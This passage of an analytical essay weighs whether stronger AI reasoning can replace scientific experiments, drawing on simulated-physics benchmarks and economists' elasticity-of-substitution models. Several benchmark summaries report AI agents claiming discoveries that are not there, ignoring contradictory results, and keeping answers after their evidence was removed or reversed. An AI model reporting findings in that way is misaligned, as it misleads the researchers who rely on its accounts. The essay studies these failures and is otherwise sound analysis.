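The two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, used additional rounds differently. GPT-5.5 was well ahead with a limit of 2, 4 or 8 rounds, but Opus 4.7 improved steadily and overtook it at 16. After the fourth round, GPT-5.5's predictions kept getting more accurate, but its explanations and pass rate hardly improved. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it, whereas Opus 4.7 more readily revises its account of how the world works.

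Which model needs fewer experiments therefore depends on the goal. GPT-5.5 was the better choice for someone limited to four rounds, while Opus 4.7, using all 16, was better for finding the correct explanation of a strange world. The models ran at their default reasoning settings, medium for GPT-5.5 and high for Opus 4.7, so some of the difference could come from the amount of reasoning.

Wiemann and colleagues also had the simulator place the particles at random. Both leading models did better when they chose their own experiments. The open models, whose weights anyone can download, did about equally well either way. Only the stronger models seem to have been able to choose useful experiments, which fits the split in SciGame.

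Even a strong model doesn't apply this skill reliably. In the world where the force reverses, Opus 4.7 succeeded once after noticing that the particles' speeds rose and fell. It measured over longer times, found the rhythm and submitted the right law after four rounds. In another attempt, it guessed from the first data that the force weakens in proportion to distance, then measured over shorter and shorter times, which were too short for the force to reverse. After five rounds it was confident in the wrong law, although it had 11 rounds left and one long measurement could have revealed the mistake.

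### Noticing that something is odd

In both of these tests, the model is told that there is a law to find. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) don't tell the model this. Their system, LongChang, puts a model in a simulated room with balls and boxes and invites it to explore. In 14 of the 15 scenes, one law of physics is altered. A discovery counts only if the model's report describes the altered law correctly and supports it with experiments.

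GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 7 of 42 attempts (17%), and the other 11 models made none. In one scene, a force pushes a red ball north, but any push or throw switches the force off for a while. When the ball started moving unexpectedly, Astra dropped its planned test and investigated. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its plan.

Astra sometimes chose its experiments very well. In another scene, a red and a blue ball changed colours when they collided. The balls might have been swapping colours, or each might have been flipping to the other colour independently. Colliding red with blue can't separate these explanations, because both predict the same result. Astra collided two red balls, and they stayed red, which ruled out independent flipping.

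Astra didn't make more discoveries when Yang and colleagues raised its limit from 100 turns to 500. It still stopped after about 40 turns, and made 6 discoveries instead of 7. It made 12, with fewer turns per attempt, when they told it that the laws might be different and gave it a clue about each scene. It made only 2 when they took away its ability to build instruments, such as a pendulum or a weighing platform. These are small numbers, but the last result suggests that a good reasoner benefits a lot from better ways to measure.

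Claude Opus 5 described the altered law correctly in 17% of attempts, nearly as often as Astra, but none of its reports had enough experimental support. It arguably needed fewer experiments to reach the truth, but a reader who saw only the reports would need more experiments to tell a correct guess from a wrong one. Models also reported things that weren't there. In the one scene with ordinary physics, the graders rejected 36% of all the models' reports for false discoveries or unsupported explanations.

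### Old lessons, more thought or another try

Knowing the laws of physics doesn't always remove the need to experiment. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles where the model has to place one ball so that it sets off a chain of collisions. In the catapult puzzle, the ball has to land on an arm and fling a second ball into a basket. The physics is ordinary, but in one version, changing the drop height by half a unit moved the landing point by 5.7 units. By itself, GPT-6 Astra solved one of the two hardest puzzles 6% of the time and never solved the other.

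Chandra and colleagues then let models practise on other versions of each puzzle and write notes on what they learned, such as where to drop the ball first and what to do if it overshoots. With these notes, Astra solved 100% and 76% of new versions, using about 45% fewer turns.

Their results for a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, separate the contributions of old data, thinking and new data. Its average success on the two puzzles was:

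| What the model had | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Neither notes nor new experiments | 0% |
| Notes only | 19% |
| Notes and longer reasoning | 45% |
| Notes, and whether each new attempt succeeded | 90% |
| Notes, and full results from new experiments | 91% |

Longer reasoning more than doubled the success rate without any new experiment. But learning whether each attempt had worked raised it much further, even though that feedback contains at most one bit per attempt. The notes also came from experiments, so the 45% reflects both better thinking and data the model had collected earlier.

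The notes helped with unfamiliar laws too. Chandra and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, in two of Wiemann and colleagues' worlds. Notes from earlier attempts raised its average explanation score from 0.52 to 0.85 in the world where the force reverses, and from 0.58 to 0.92 in the other.

### Do AI systems use the evidence they have?

An AI system could also need many experiments because it wastes the results. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight areas, from identifying dissolved chemicals to working out the wiring of a circuit. In 68% of the runs they examined, the agent ignored at least one result it had obtained. In 71% it never revised a belief, and it changed its mind because of a contradictory result in only 26%.

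The models in that study were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, all well behind the current ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the steps in all the runs, including its own, using only what the agents wrote, so it could have missed cases where an agent took a result into account without mentioning it. The failures are probably real, since they resemble the failed attempt by Opus 4.7 above, but the exact percentages may be a poor guide to today's systems.

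In a statistical analysis of what predicted success, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41% of the explained variation and the surrounding software for only 1.5%. Still, instructions can change how an agent works. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports that an agent with ordinary planning instructions moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence but never explicitly updated its beliefs, while an agent that followed a dedicated procedure did update them explicitly.

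Newer agents have a related problem. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer from biological data. Agents built on Claude often noticed that it was missing but still gave answers that earned 77% of the credit. When researchers reversed the evidence to support a different answer, the agents often kept the original one.

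This makes some impressive results harder to interpret. An agent that reaches a published conclusion from very little data may be recalling the conclusion or guessing what biologists would expect. It would seem to need fewer experiments, but it would be confidently mistaken on questions where the expected answer is wrong. Altered laws are useful because they reveal when an agent is relying on recall or expectation.

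*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) finds that agents don't consistently submit the best of the laws they have come up with. Better judgement could therefore improve their results without additional observations.

### How far do simulated worlds carry over?

All the laws in SciGame are exact formulas with a few known inputs, and the simulator has no random noise. In a real laboratory, researchers often don't know which quantities matter, and their instruments drift. Wiemann and colleagues' worlds are closer to real laboratory conditions because they include noise and hidden structure, but most have 35 particles or fewer and none has a faulty instrument.

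Noise can greatly reduce models' performance. An older and larger test, *NewtonBench* (Zheng, 2025), contains 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, each based on an altered version of a known law. According to Wiemann and colleagues, leading models solved about 30% of the complex tasks, and a very small amount of noise halved their performance. Yet a later paper, *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), runs Gemini models on the same 324 tasks without noise.

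A good reasoner can sometimes plan around noise. In one of Wiemann and colleagues' worlds, Opus 4.7 still gave good explanations when the noise was ten times the usual level. After seeing two identical experiments give very different results, it chose to run longer experiments and average many of them, which was a better plan but took more data. In another world, with only two particles, explanations became much worse once the noise exceeded 20%.

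The samples are also small. Each percentage in the table of recent laws comes from 72 attempts, so a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because three attempts at the same law are likely to succeed or fail together. The differences between Astra and the Qwen models are large enough to be reliable, but those between neighbouring rows may not be.

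These limits make the tests a poor guide to how many experiments a real project could avoid. They are better evidence of how models rank, since every model faced the same simplifications. But a more capable model usually differs in what it has read as well as in how well it thinks, which makes it hard to credit a higher rank to better thinking alone. The altered laws reduce this problem but don't remove it, because a model that knows more kinds of formula has more candidates to try.

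### Where no experiment is needed

Mathematics shows what AI can do by thinking alone. A computer can check a proof line by line, so a wrong idea wastes only computing time. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis that November.

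The agents could try and discard ideas as fast as computers allowed. They had centuries of written mathematics to build on and didn't have to wait for new observations. But the fluid-flow result establishes only what the equations imply. Nobody expects to see water moving infinitely fast, because the equations describe a perfectly continuous fluid, whereas real water is made of molecules. To find out where the equations stop being accurate, someone has to measure a real fluid or rely on a better theory that earlier measurements support.

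Scientists report a more mixed effect on research in general. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The study concludes that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing.

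A growing backlog suggests that many scientists now produce ideas faster than they can test them, but it doesn't show whether the ideas are better. A very good reasoner might shrink the backlog by showing that most of the hypotheses conflict with existing data. Perhaps this happened for some of the 25%, but they could also have found faster ways to run their tests. The survey relied on scientists' accounts of their own work, so it can't show whether they now need fewer experiments per discovery.

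## Would a fixed number of experiments cap progress however good the thinking?

A scientist with a growing backlog of untested hypotheses is short of experiments. If AI made thinking a thousand times more plentiful while the number of experiments stayed the same, science might speed up enormously or hardly at all. Economists have a standard formula for such problems, which they usually apply to workers and machines.

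### The formula

With thinking and experiments as the two inputs, the formula is

output = [a(qL)^ρ + (1 − a)(eE)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

- Output is the rate of progress, such as useful discoveries per year.
- L is the amount of thinking and q is its quality.
- E is the number of experiments per year and e is how much researchers learn from each.
- a is the share of research tasks that thinking can do. The other tasks, a share of 1 − a, need experiments.
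- ρ (the Greek letter rho) determines how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so thinking and experiments are complements if ρ is below 0.

Suppose a is 0.5 and q, L, e and E all start at 1. Output then also starts at 1, which stands for today's rate of progress.

The case ρ = −1 is the easiest to work out by hand, because the formula becomes

output = 1 / (0.5/(qL) + 0.5/(eE)).

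Ten times as much thinking raises output to 1/(0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 1.8. With unlimited thinking the first term vanishes, and output reaches 1/0.5 = 2. The same thing happens for any ρ below 0, because a huge number raised to a negative power is almost zero. Only the experiments are left, and output approaches

ceiling = (1 − a)^(1/ρ) × eE.

| ρ | Elasticity | Output with 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
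|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |

At ρ = 0 the formula turns into (qL)^a × (eE)^(1−a), which grows without limit, though slowly.

The row for ρ = −1 describes the imaginary laboratory that started with 40 experiments and would always need at least 20 to match its original results. With unlimited thinking, it could get the same results from 20 experiments or twice the results from all 40.

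A cap on the rate of progress doesn't limit how far science eventually gets. At 5.7 times today's rate, a century of progress would take about 18 years.

Nobody knows the right value of ρ for research in general, and most estimates concern labour and capital. The figure of −0.4 comes from a 2014 study by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, who found an elasticity of 0.7 in American manufacturing. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, gives −1.2 to −0.15 as the range of economists' estimates, which implies ceilings from about 2 to about 100. Davidson adds that the ratio of labour to capital in such studies often varies by only a factor of two or so. That is a serious weakness. Even with ten times the thinking, output would be 2.8 at ρ = −0.2, where there is a ceiling, and 3.2 at ρ = 0, where there is none. Someone who had seen only a twofold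 variation could easily confuse the two cases.

### Three places where intelligence can enter

Better thinking could change q, e or a, even if ρ never changes.

Raising q does not raise the ceiling. Only the product of q and L matters in this formula, so one scientist who is twice as good counts the same as two ordinary ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models that treat quality this way because they imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This is a good objection, and it suggests that much of what makes a scientist good belongs in e or a rather than q.

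The ceiling rises in proportion to e. In the simulated force worlds, Murphy's agent needed about a fifth as many experiments as a language model working alone to reach the same accuracy. If e accounts for the whole difference, it rose about fivefold, which would raise the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 from 5.7 to 29.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include a similar factor in a model of AI research. They count how many experiments near the size of the largest AI models a company can afford:

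experiments = x × (computing power for research) / (computing power to train its largest models).

If researchers can learn as much from a trial a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000, and the company can in effect run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that when the elasticity is below 1, research effort has an upper bound, however many AI researchers the company runs. There is still a bound if x is fixed, but if AI systems kept getting better at learning from small trials, x and the bound would both keep rising.

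The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts how AI might speed up AI research, also separates two skills. Better coding lets a company set up experiments faster. Better "research taste" means choosing more useful experiments and learning more from them, which is close to a higher e. In the model, coding improvements matter less as the company runs short of computing power for experiments, so an intelligence explosion would have to come mainly from taste. Many of the model's numbers are guesses, but this result follows from its structure.

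Better thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed only so far. For example, it takes ten yes-or-no tests to be sure of finding one contaminated water sample among 1,024.

Moving tasks from experiment to thought raises a, as happened when chemists began to predict the structures of many proteins instead of measuring them. At ρ = −0.4, raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the ceiling on output from 5.7 to 0.1^(−2.5) ≈ 316. But raising a doesn't increase output by itself while thinking is scarce. For example, if q, L, e and E are all 1, output is 1 whatever the value of a.

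The next table, again for ρ = −0.4, compares these changes:

| What changes | Output with 100 times the thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| q rises tenfold | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| e rises tenfold | 24 | 57 |
| a rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 34 | 316 |
| e rises tenfold and a rises to 0.9 | 70 | 3,160 |

Raising *a* changes the ceiling greatly, but it gets harder as *a* increases, because the remaining tasks increasingly depend on unrecorded contingent facts, such as whether a drug helps patients.

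### How close is a field to its ceiling already?

These ceilings are multiples of today's output, so they depend on the assumption that thinking and experiments matter equally today. A commenter on Davidson's essay shows how misleading this can be by imagining a world with today's computers but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times slower than a typical one. Someone there could apply the formula with ρ = −0.4 and conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would progress only a few times faster than Bob. That is absurd, because today's AI companies already progress far faster than he could.

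Davidson replies that Bob's world isn't balanced. Bob can't use the computers he has, so more of them would be worthless and more researchers would be worth a great deal. Today's AI companies pay heavily for both, which suggests that neither input is the only bottleneck.

We can build the starting point into the calculation. Let s be the percentage by which output rises when the number of experiments rises by 1%. The ceiling is then s^(1/ρ) times current output. At ρ = −0.4, that gives:

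- 316 times if s is 0.1, as it might be in a field with plenty of unexplained data;
- 5.7 times if s is 0.5;
- 1.3 times if s is 0.9, as it might be for a company with a good drug and only trials left to run.

If a laboratory divides its budget optimally, s equals the share it spends on experiments. So we could roughly estimate a field's ceiling from its spending, though we would still need to know ρ.

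The same commenter also objects that computing power for AI experiments has grown about 100 million-fold in 13 years, while human research labour has grown perhaps 1,000 to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, companies should now have more computing power than their researchers can use, and should be spending a falling share of their budgets on it, but that share isn't falling. Davidson finds this compelling if the input is computing power, but less so if it is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. Those models have grown too, and companies need far more computing power to run the same number of these experiments. So the formula can give very different answers depending on what we count as an experiment.

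### Benjamin Jones's model

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) tries to answer Amodei's question about the marginal returns to intelligence. Jones divides research into many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do some. "Machines" includes both AI and equipment such as microscopes and telescopes. A parameter θ (theta) plays the same role as ρ, so when it is below 0, badly performed tasks hold back the rest. The laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

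For θ = −1, Jones's general formula implies that progress, compared with research that people do entirely by themselves, is

1 / [γ/√C + (1 − γ)]².

Here γ (gamma) is the share of tasks that machines do, and C is how much more work they do per dollar than people would on those tasks. If machines become perfect, C grows without limit and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − γ)². Progress would then be 4 times as fast if machines did half the tasks, and 100 times as fast if they did 90%.

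Jones replies to Amodei that the return to machine intelligence equals the machines' share of research spending. If machines get 1% better and account for a third of the spending, progress speeds up by a third of 1%. American and OECD figures suggest that about two thirds of research spending goes on people. That leaves at most a third for machines, since the rest also pays for buildings and materials.

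This share falls as machines improve. When a machine does its tasks very cheaply, the laboratory spends less on them and more on whatever is holding it up. If machines do half the tasks and θ is −1, their share of spending changes as follows:

| Machines' cost advantage over people (C) | Machines' share of spending | Gain in progress if machines get 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.33% |
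| 100 | 9% | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |

Jones gives an example from economics. A computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists' progress in understanding the economy hasn't sped up nearly as much.

If machines now do half the tasks with a third of the spending, they have already made research 1.8 times as fast as it would be without them. Making them perfect at those tasks would make it only 2.25 times as fast as today. If AI could perfect only half of those tasks, because the rest need things like centrifuges and particle accelerators, research would be 1.44 times as fast. But if perfect machines also took over 90% of the tasks that people do now, it would be 225 times as fast. If they took over only a quarter, it would be 4 times as fast. In this model, the number of tasks AI can do matters much more than how well it does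 them. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly argues that large gains in economic growth won't come until AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

Benjamin Jones bases θ = −1 on a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found values below 0 in every field, with a median of about −1. But they compared teams of different people, so their result is only indirect evidence about what happens when machines improve, or when AI thinks much better and the number of experiments stays the same.

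Even the small gains in this model could matter a lot. If productivity growth rose by a factor of 1.44, from 1.8% a year to 2.6%, living standards in 150 years would be nearly 50 times today's instead of about 15 times.

### Moving the budget towards experiments

Jones's model gives a speed-up of 4 when perfect machines do half the tasks, while the formula for thinking and experiments gave a ceiling of 2 for the same strength of bottleneck. The difference comes from the budget. With a fixed number of experiments, unlimited thinking doubles output. But if thinking used to take half the budget and now costs almost nothing, the laboratory can use the freed money to run twice as many experiments, which doubles output again.

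The speed-up of 100 works the same way. Perfecting 90% of the tasks raises output tenfold if spending on the other 10% stays the same. Moving the whole budget to those tasks gives them ten times as much money, which raises output another tenfold.

At ρ = −0.4, being able to move money from thinking to trials raises the ceiling from 5.7 to 11.3. This helps most when thinking takes up most of the budget. A company that already spends 90% of its budget on trials can run only about 11% more of them, so its ceiling rises from 1.3 to about 1.4.

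People can move between tasks as well. Tadepalli models AI research as a set of tasks, some of which only humans can do. As AI takes over the others, the researchers it frees concentrate on what is left. If their number is L, the share that AI can do is α and the elasticity is σ, then research output can't exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

With Tadepalli's central estimate of σ = 0.61 and half the tasks automated, the limit is 5.9 times what the researchers could do alone, or only 3.0 times if they couldn't change tasks. Tadepalli estimates from recent trends that each doubling of cumulative research effort raises this limit about elevenfold. That is very fast, but the model covers only how AI replaces human thinking and leaves out the possibility that AI companies run short of computing power for experiments.

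Moving the budget works only if the money can buy more experiments. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, points out that beam time on accelerators and observing time on telescopes are limited. A company trying to cure a rare disease can't buy more patients either.

Prices may also rise. Jones assumes they stay the same, partly because research is only about 3% of the economy. This is reasonable for one laboratory, but if AI made thinking cheap everywhere, thousands of laboratories would compete for the same hospitals, technicians and instruments. Suppliers would eventually provide more, and governments and companies might also increase their research budgets. At any value of ρ, doubling both thinking and experiments doubles output, so the ceiling applies only while the number of experiments can't grow. For clinical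 trials that might be a few years, while a new particle collider can take decades to plan and build.

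## Does the elasticity itself rise with the quality of thinking?

In the economists' formula, ρ is a fixed number that determines how easily thinking replaces experiments. If better thinking could raise ρ from below 0 to 0, progress would no longer have a ceiling.

### Why ρ might be higher than the estimates

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson argues that economists' estimates of ρ are too low for AI research. The estimates come from studies where the number of workers varied but not their ability, so they provide little evidence about the effect of making workers smarter. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times, slightly above 5.7, the maximum speed-up from unlimited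 thinking at ρ = −0.4. So if the guess is right, and the best researchers differ from the median ones only in how much thinking they contribute, ρ must be above −0.4.

Davidson also objects that the formula treats research as limited by its weakest link, when AI researchers may have several routes to the same result. They could extrapolate from very small experiments, design better experiments, write better software around existing models, or use one model's output to train the next. Each route has its own ρ, and researchers need only one that works. A better reasoner would presumably find more routes and pick the one that depends least on experiments.

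Davidson's most extreme example involves an unlimited number of AI researchers. An experiment in AI research usually means training a neural network and measuring how well it does. Training is arithmetic, so enough researchers could do it in their heads. Davidson admits that this isn't feasible. A small training run takes about 10¹⁸ operations, and a person doing one per second would need about 32 billion years. AI researchers would be faster, but they also run on chips, and doing the arithmetic by reasoning would use far more computing power than running the experiment. The example does show that ρ can't stay below 0 in the absolute limit, at least for experiments of this kind.

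Davidson concludes that ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which implies a ceiling of at least 32 times today's speed. He concludes this partly because he judges a ceiling below 10 times implausible, given everything abundant researchers could do. But most of these arguments are about how AI research differs from manufacturing. Only the one about separate routes gives a clear reason for ρ to rise as the reasoners improve.

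### Methods that nobody has invented yet

Economists have a more developed version of that argument. In *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, Charles Jones (2003) tried to explain why most estimates of the elasticity between labour and capital are below 1, while steady growth with ever cheaper equipment seems to require an elasticity of exactly 1. He argues that a production method is an idea that suits a particular mix of inputs. It works badly with any other mix, so the elasticity is low in the short run. If the mix changes, people eventually invent methods that suit the new one, so the elasticity is higher in the long run.

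Suppose a laboratory's current method takes 40 experiments and 40 days of thinking, and extra thinking can't make up for a missing experiment. The elasticity of this method is zero. The laboratory then invents three more methods, which also have zero elasticity but need 20 experiments and 80 days, 10 experiments and 160 days, or 5 experiments and 320 days. The table shows which of the four methods it should use as experiments get more expensive.

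| Cost of an experiment, in days of thinking | Cheapest method | Total cost, in days | Total cost with the original method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 experiments, 40 days | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 20 experiments, 80 days | 160 | 200 |
| 16 | 10 experiments, 160 days | 320 | 680 |
| 64 | 5 experiments, 320 days | 640 | 2,600 |

Each time the relative price of experiments quadruples, the ratio of thinking to experiments also quadruples. The elasticity across the whole set of methods is therefore 1, even though it is zero for each one. Economists call the curve through the best available methods an envelope.

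Charles Jones proves that the long-run elasticity is exactly 1 if the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution, in which very good ideas are rare but not vanishingly so. A different distribution could give a different elasticity. In *Appropriate Technology and the Labour Share* (2015), León-Ledesma and Satchi also find that the long-run elasticity depends on the shape of the set of possible methods, while the cost of switching methods keeps the short-run elasticity low.

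Suppose instead that the only other methods anyone could invent for the laboratory need 30 experiments and 60 days, 25 experiments and 100 days, or 22 experiments and 220 days. These lie on a curve with an elasticity of one half, which never gets down to 20 experiments, however many days the laboratory spends. A brilliant reasoner would discover these methods sooner, but it couldn't discover better ones, because none exist.

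So better reasoners could reach the long run sooner. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise AI research in days or weeks instead of years or decades. Reorganising other sciences would probably take longer, because somebody has to check that a method that uses fewer experiments still gives the right answers.

### Three explanations for the same saving

The case against a rising elasticity is that it would look much the same as a gain in the quality of thinking (q), in what each experiment teaches (e) or in the share of tasks that thinking can do (a).

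Take a laboratory with an elasticity of one half that needs 40 experiments and 40 days of thinking. It hires better reasoners and now gets the same result from 20 experiments and 80 days. The old staff could never have managed with 20, however long they thought, so a rise in q can't explain this by itself. But any of the following could:

| What changed | Experiments needed with 80 days | 160 days | 320 days | Unlimited thinking |
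|---|---|---|---|---|
| The elasticity rose to 1 | 20 | 10 | 5 | Almost none |
| Thinking can do two thirds of the tasks instead of half | 20 | 16 | 14.5 | 13.3 |
| Each experiment teaches a third more | 20 | 17 | 16 | 15 |

All three explanations fit the saving exactly, and they come apart only when the laboratory thinks for longer.

Davidson's evidence has the same weakness. If the best AI researchers think six times as well and learn six times as much from each experiment, progress is six times as fast at any value of ρ. Switching to a route that needs fewer experiments could simply raise a. Another commenter on Davidson's essay writes that smarter researchers speed up progress by getting more insight from each experiment and choosing better ones, which describes a rise in e.

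Benjamin Jones's model of research, which has a parameter θ in place of ρ, produces large differences between fields even when θ is the same in all of them. He expects a superintelligence to speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because thinking makes up nearly all the work. He expects much less speedup in drug development and particle physics, because experiments make up a large share. He also suggests a simple test. If failure at one critical step ruins the whole project, θ can't be above 0. Many projects have such a step, however good the people working on them are. For example, contamination at the factory can make even a perfectly designed drug useless.

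The example of doing experiments by thought alone doesn't apply to most sciences. The program, the data and the starting numbers determine the result of training a neural network, so a researcher who has all three can calculate it. This makes many AI experiments closer to simulations than to observations of the world. Nobody can do the same for a living cell, because what a particular cell contains can't be worked out by reasoning alone and somebody has to measure it.

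### Objections to the formula

Some readers of Davidson's essay reject the formula altogether. One is the commenter who used Bob, the lone slow researcher, to show that it can give absurd ceilings. This commenter also imagined the reverse case, a company with today's researchers whose only computer is a man with an abacus. Davidson's answer to both cases is that the inputs aren't balanced.

The commenter's next example, which is harder to dismiss, is an AI company staffed by aliens whose brains run ten times slower than ours and whose best researcher is only as good as an ordinary one at OpenAI. This company might progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, a company whose staff were better than OpenAI's by the same margin should progress about ten times faster, since it would be strange if faster and better thinking stopped helping at exactly the human level.

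At ρ = −0.4, the formula implies that a tenth of the thinking would make progress about 4 times slower, but ten times as much would make it only 2.4 times faster. Davidson thinks the example of the aliens is probably the strongest argument against a version of the formula that counts experiments near the size of the largest AI models. A defender of that version could reply that human researchers happen to be near the point where experiments become the bottleneck. AI researchers already say they want more computing power, which Davidson offers as some evidence for this coincidence.

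The commenter also proposes an alternative in which more computing power always helps but the benefit of more thinking reaches a limit. If both kept growing together, extra researchers would then eventually add nothing, which the commenter finds odd but possible.

Davidson admits that economists use the formula largely because it is mathematically convenient. There's no strong reason why the elasticity should be the same when thinking is scarce as when it is a thousand times more plentiful. If it isn't, a laboratory's elasticity could rise after it adds AI researchers because there are so many of them, even if they think no better than people do.

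### Does a bigger gain from each experiment mean a low elasticity?

We should expect better reasoners to gain more from an extra experiment at almost any elasticity. In SciGame, for example, GPT-6 Astra gained more from four observations than weaker models did. It is a mistake to conclude from such results, as people sometimes do, that thinking and experiments must be complements.

The formula has constant returns, meaning that doubling both thinking and experiments doubles output. The marginal product of experiments, which is the output that one more would add, then depends only on how much thinking there is per experiment. Adding thinking raises that ratio, as does removing experiments, and an extra experiment adds more when experiments are scarce. So with two inputs and constant returns, more of one never lowers the marginal product of the other, and leaves it unchanged only if the inputs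 are perfect substitutes.

The next table shows this for a laboratory that starts with one unit of each input and then gets 100 times as much thinking.

| Elasticity | Marginal product of experiments at first | With 100 times the thinking | Rise in output from 1% more experiments, with 100 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.96 | 0.99% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.09% |

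The marginal product rises in every row, and it ends up higher at an elasticity of 2 than at one half. The last column is more informative because it starts at 0.5% in all three rows, then, as thinking becomes plentiful, rises towards 1% if the inputs are complements and falls towards zero if the elasticity is above 1. To learn about the elasticity, we would therefore have to compare percentages for the same reasoner with different amounts of thinking.

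### Why the records rarely settle it

Historical data might seem a good source for such comparisons. But suppose a laboratory's records show the following:

- In 2010 an experiment cost as much as a day of thinking. The laboratory used 40 experiments and 40 days a year, and made one discovery.
- In 2020 an experiment cost four times as much as a day of thinking. The laboratory used 20 experiments and 80 days, and made two discoveries.

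One explanation is that the elasticity is 1 and the laboratory became twice as productive at everything. Another is that its researchers learned to get four times as much out of each experiment, so 20 experiments in 2020 taught them as much as 80 would have in 2010. What they learned from experiments cost the same as before relative to thinking, so they had no reason to change the balance between the two. They had twice as much of each, and output doubled. This second explanation works for any elasticity.

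Economists call the second kind of change biased technical change, because it makes one input more productive relative to the other. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) proved the general result in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*: records of output, inputs and marginal products over time can't identify the elasticity by themselves. According to Oberfield and Raval's *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, economists also need price changes that are unrelated to the bias of technical change.

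Many economists have instead assumed that the bias follows a steady trend, and they typically find that labour and capital are complements. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, object that this "simply assumes it away". Charles Jones notes that ignoring the bias also causes problems, because it pushes estimates towards 1. However, in tests on artificial data, Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, found conditions under which economists can estimate the elasticity and the bias together. It helps to fit the production formula jointly with the equations for how firms choose their inputs, instead of fitting one equation alone. Their method still relies on assumptions about how the bias changes.

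The problem is worse for AI and experiments, because a better AI system probably changes q, e and a at once. The result also depends on which input is compared with researchers. When Whitfill and Wu fitted the formula to data from four AI companies, they estimated that researchers and computing power are substitutes, but that researchers and experiments near the size of the largest models are complements.

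A controlled test would be much better. Researchers could give one AI system many combinations of thinking time and experiments, record which combinations work equally well, and then repeat the test with a better system. If the elasticity rises, the curve through those combinations should get straighter as well as lower.

### Model size and training text

Researchers who train language models have done something similar with two other inputs, model size and the amount of training text. Text corresponds to experimental data. Model size is an imperfect stand-in for thinking, but a larger model does more computation on each piece of text and usually learns more from it.

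The best-known description of this trade-off is the 2022 Chinchilla law:

loss = floor + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts new text, N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model (its parameters), and D is the number of tokens of text. If α and β both equal some number x, the combinations of N and D that give the same loss are those of the economists' formula with ρ = −x. The elasticity is then

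1/(1 + x).

The original estimates were 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, which put the elasticity between 0.75 and 0.78. So model size and text are complements, and no model, however large, can make up for a severe shortage of text.

AI companies' computing power is growing much faster than the supply of text, so researchers have looked for better ways to train on a fixed amount of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used 200 million tokens and set no limit on computation. With standard methods, the best loss was 3.75, and larger models and more passes through the text eventually made it worse because the models memorised the text. They then greatly strengthened weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small and discourages memorising, and estimated that a model of unlimited size would reach 3.43. By also averaging the predictions of many separately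 trained models, they estimated a limit of 3.17. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

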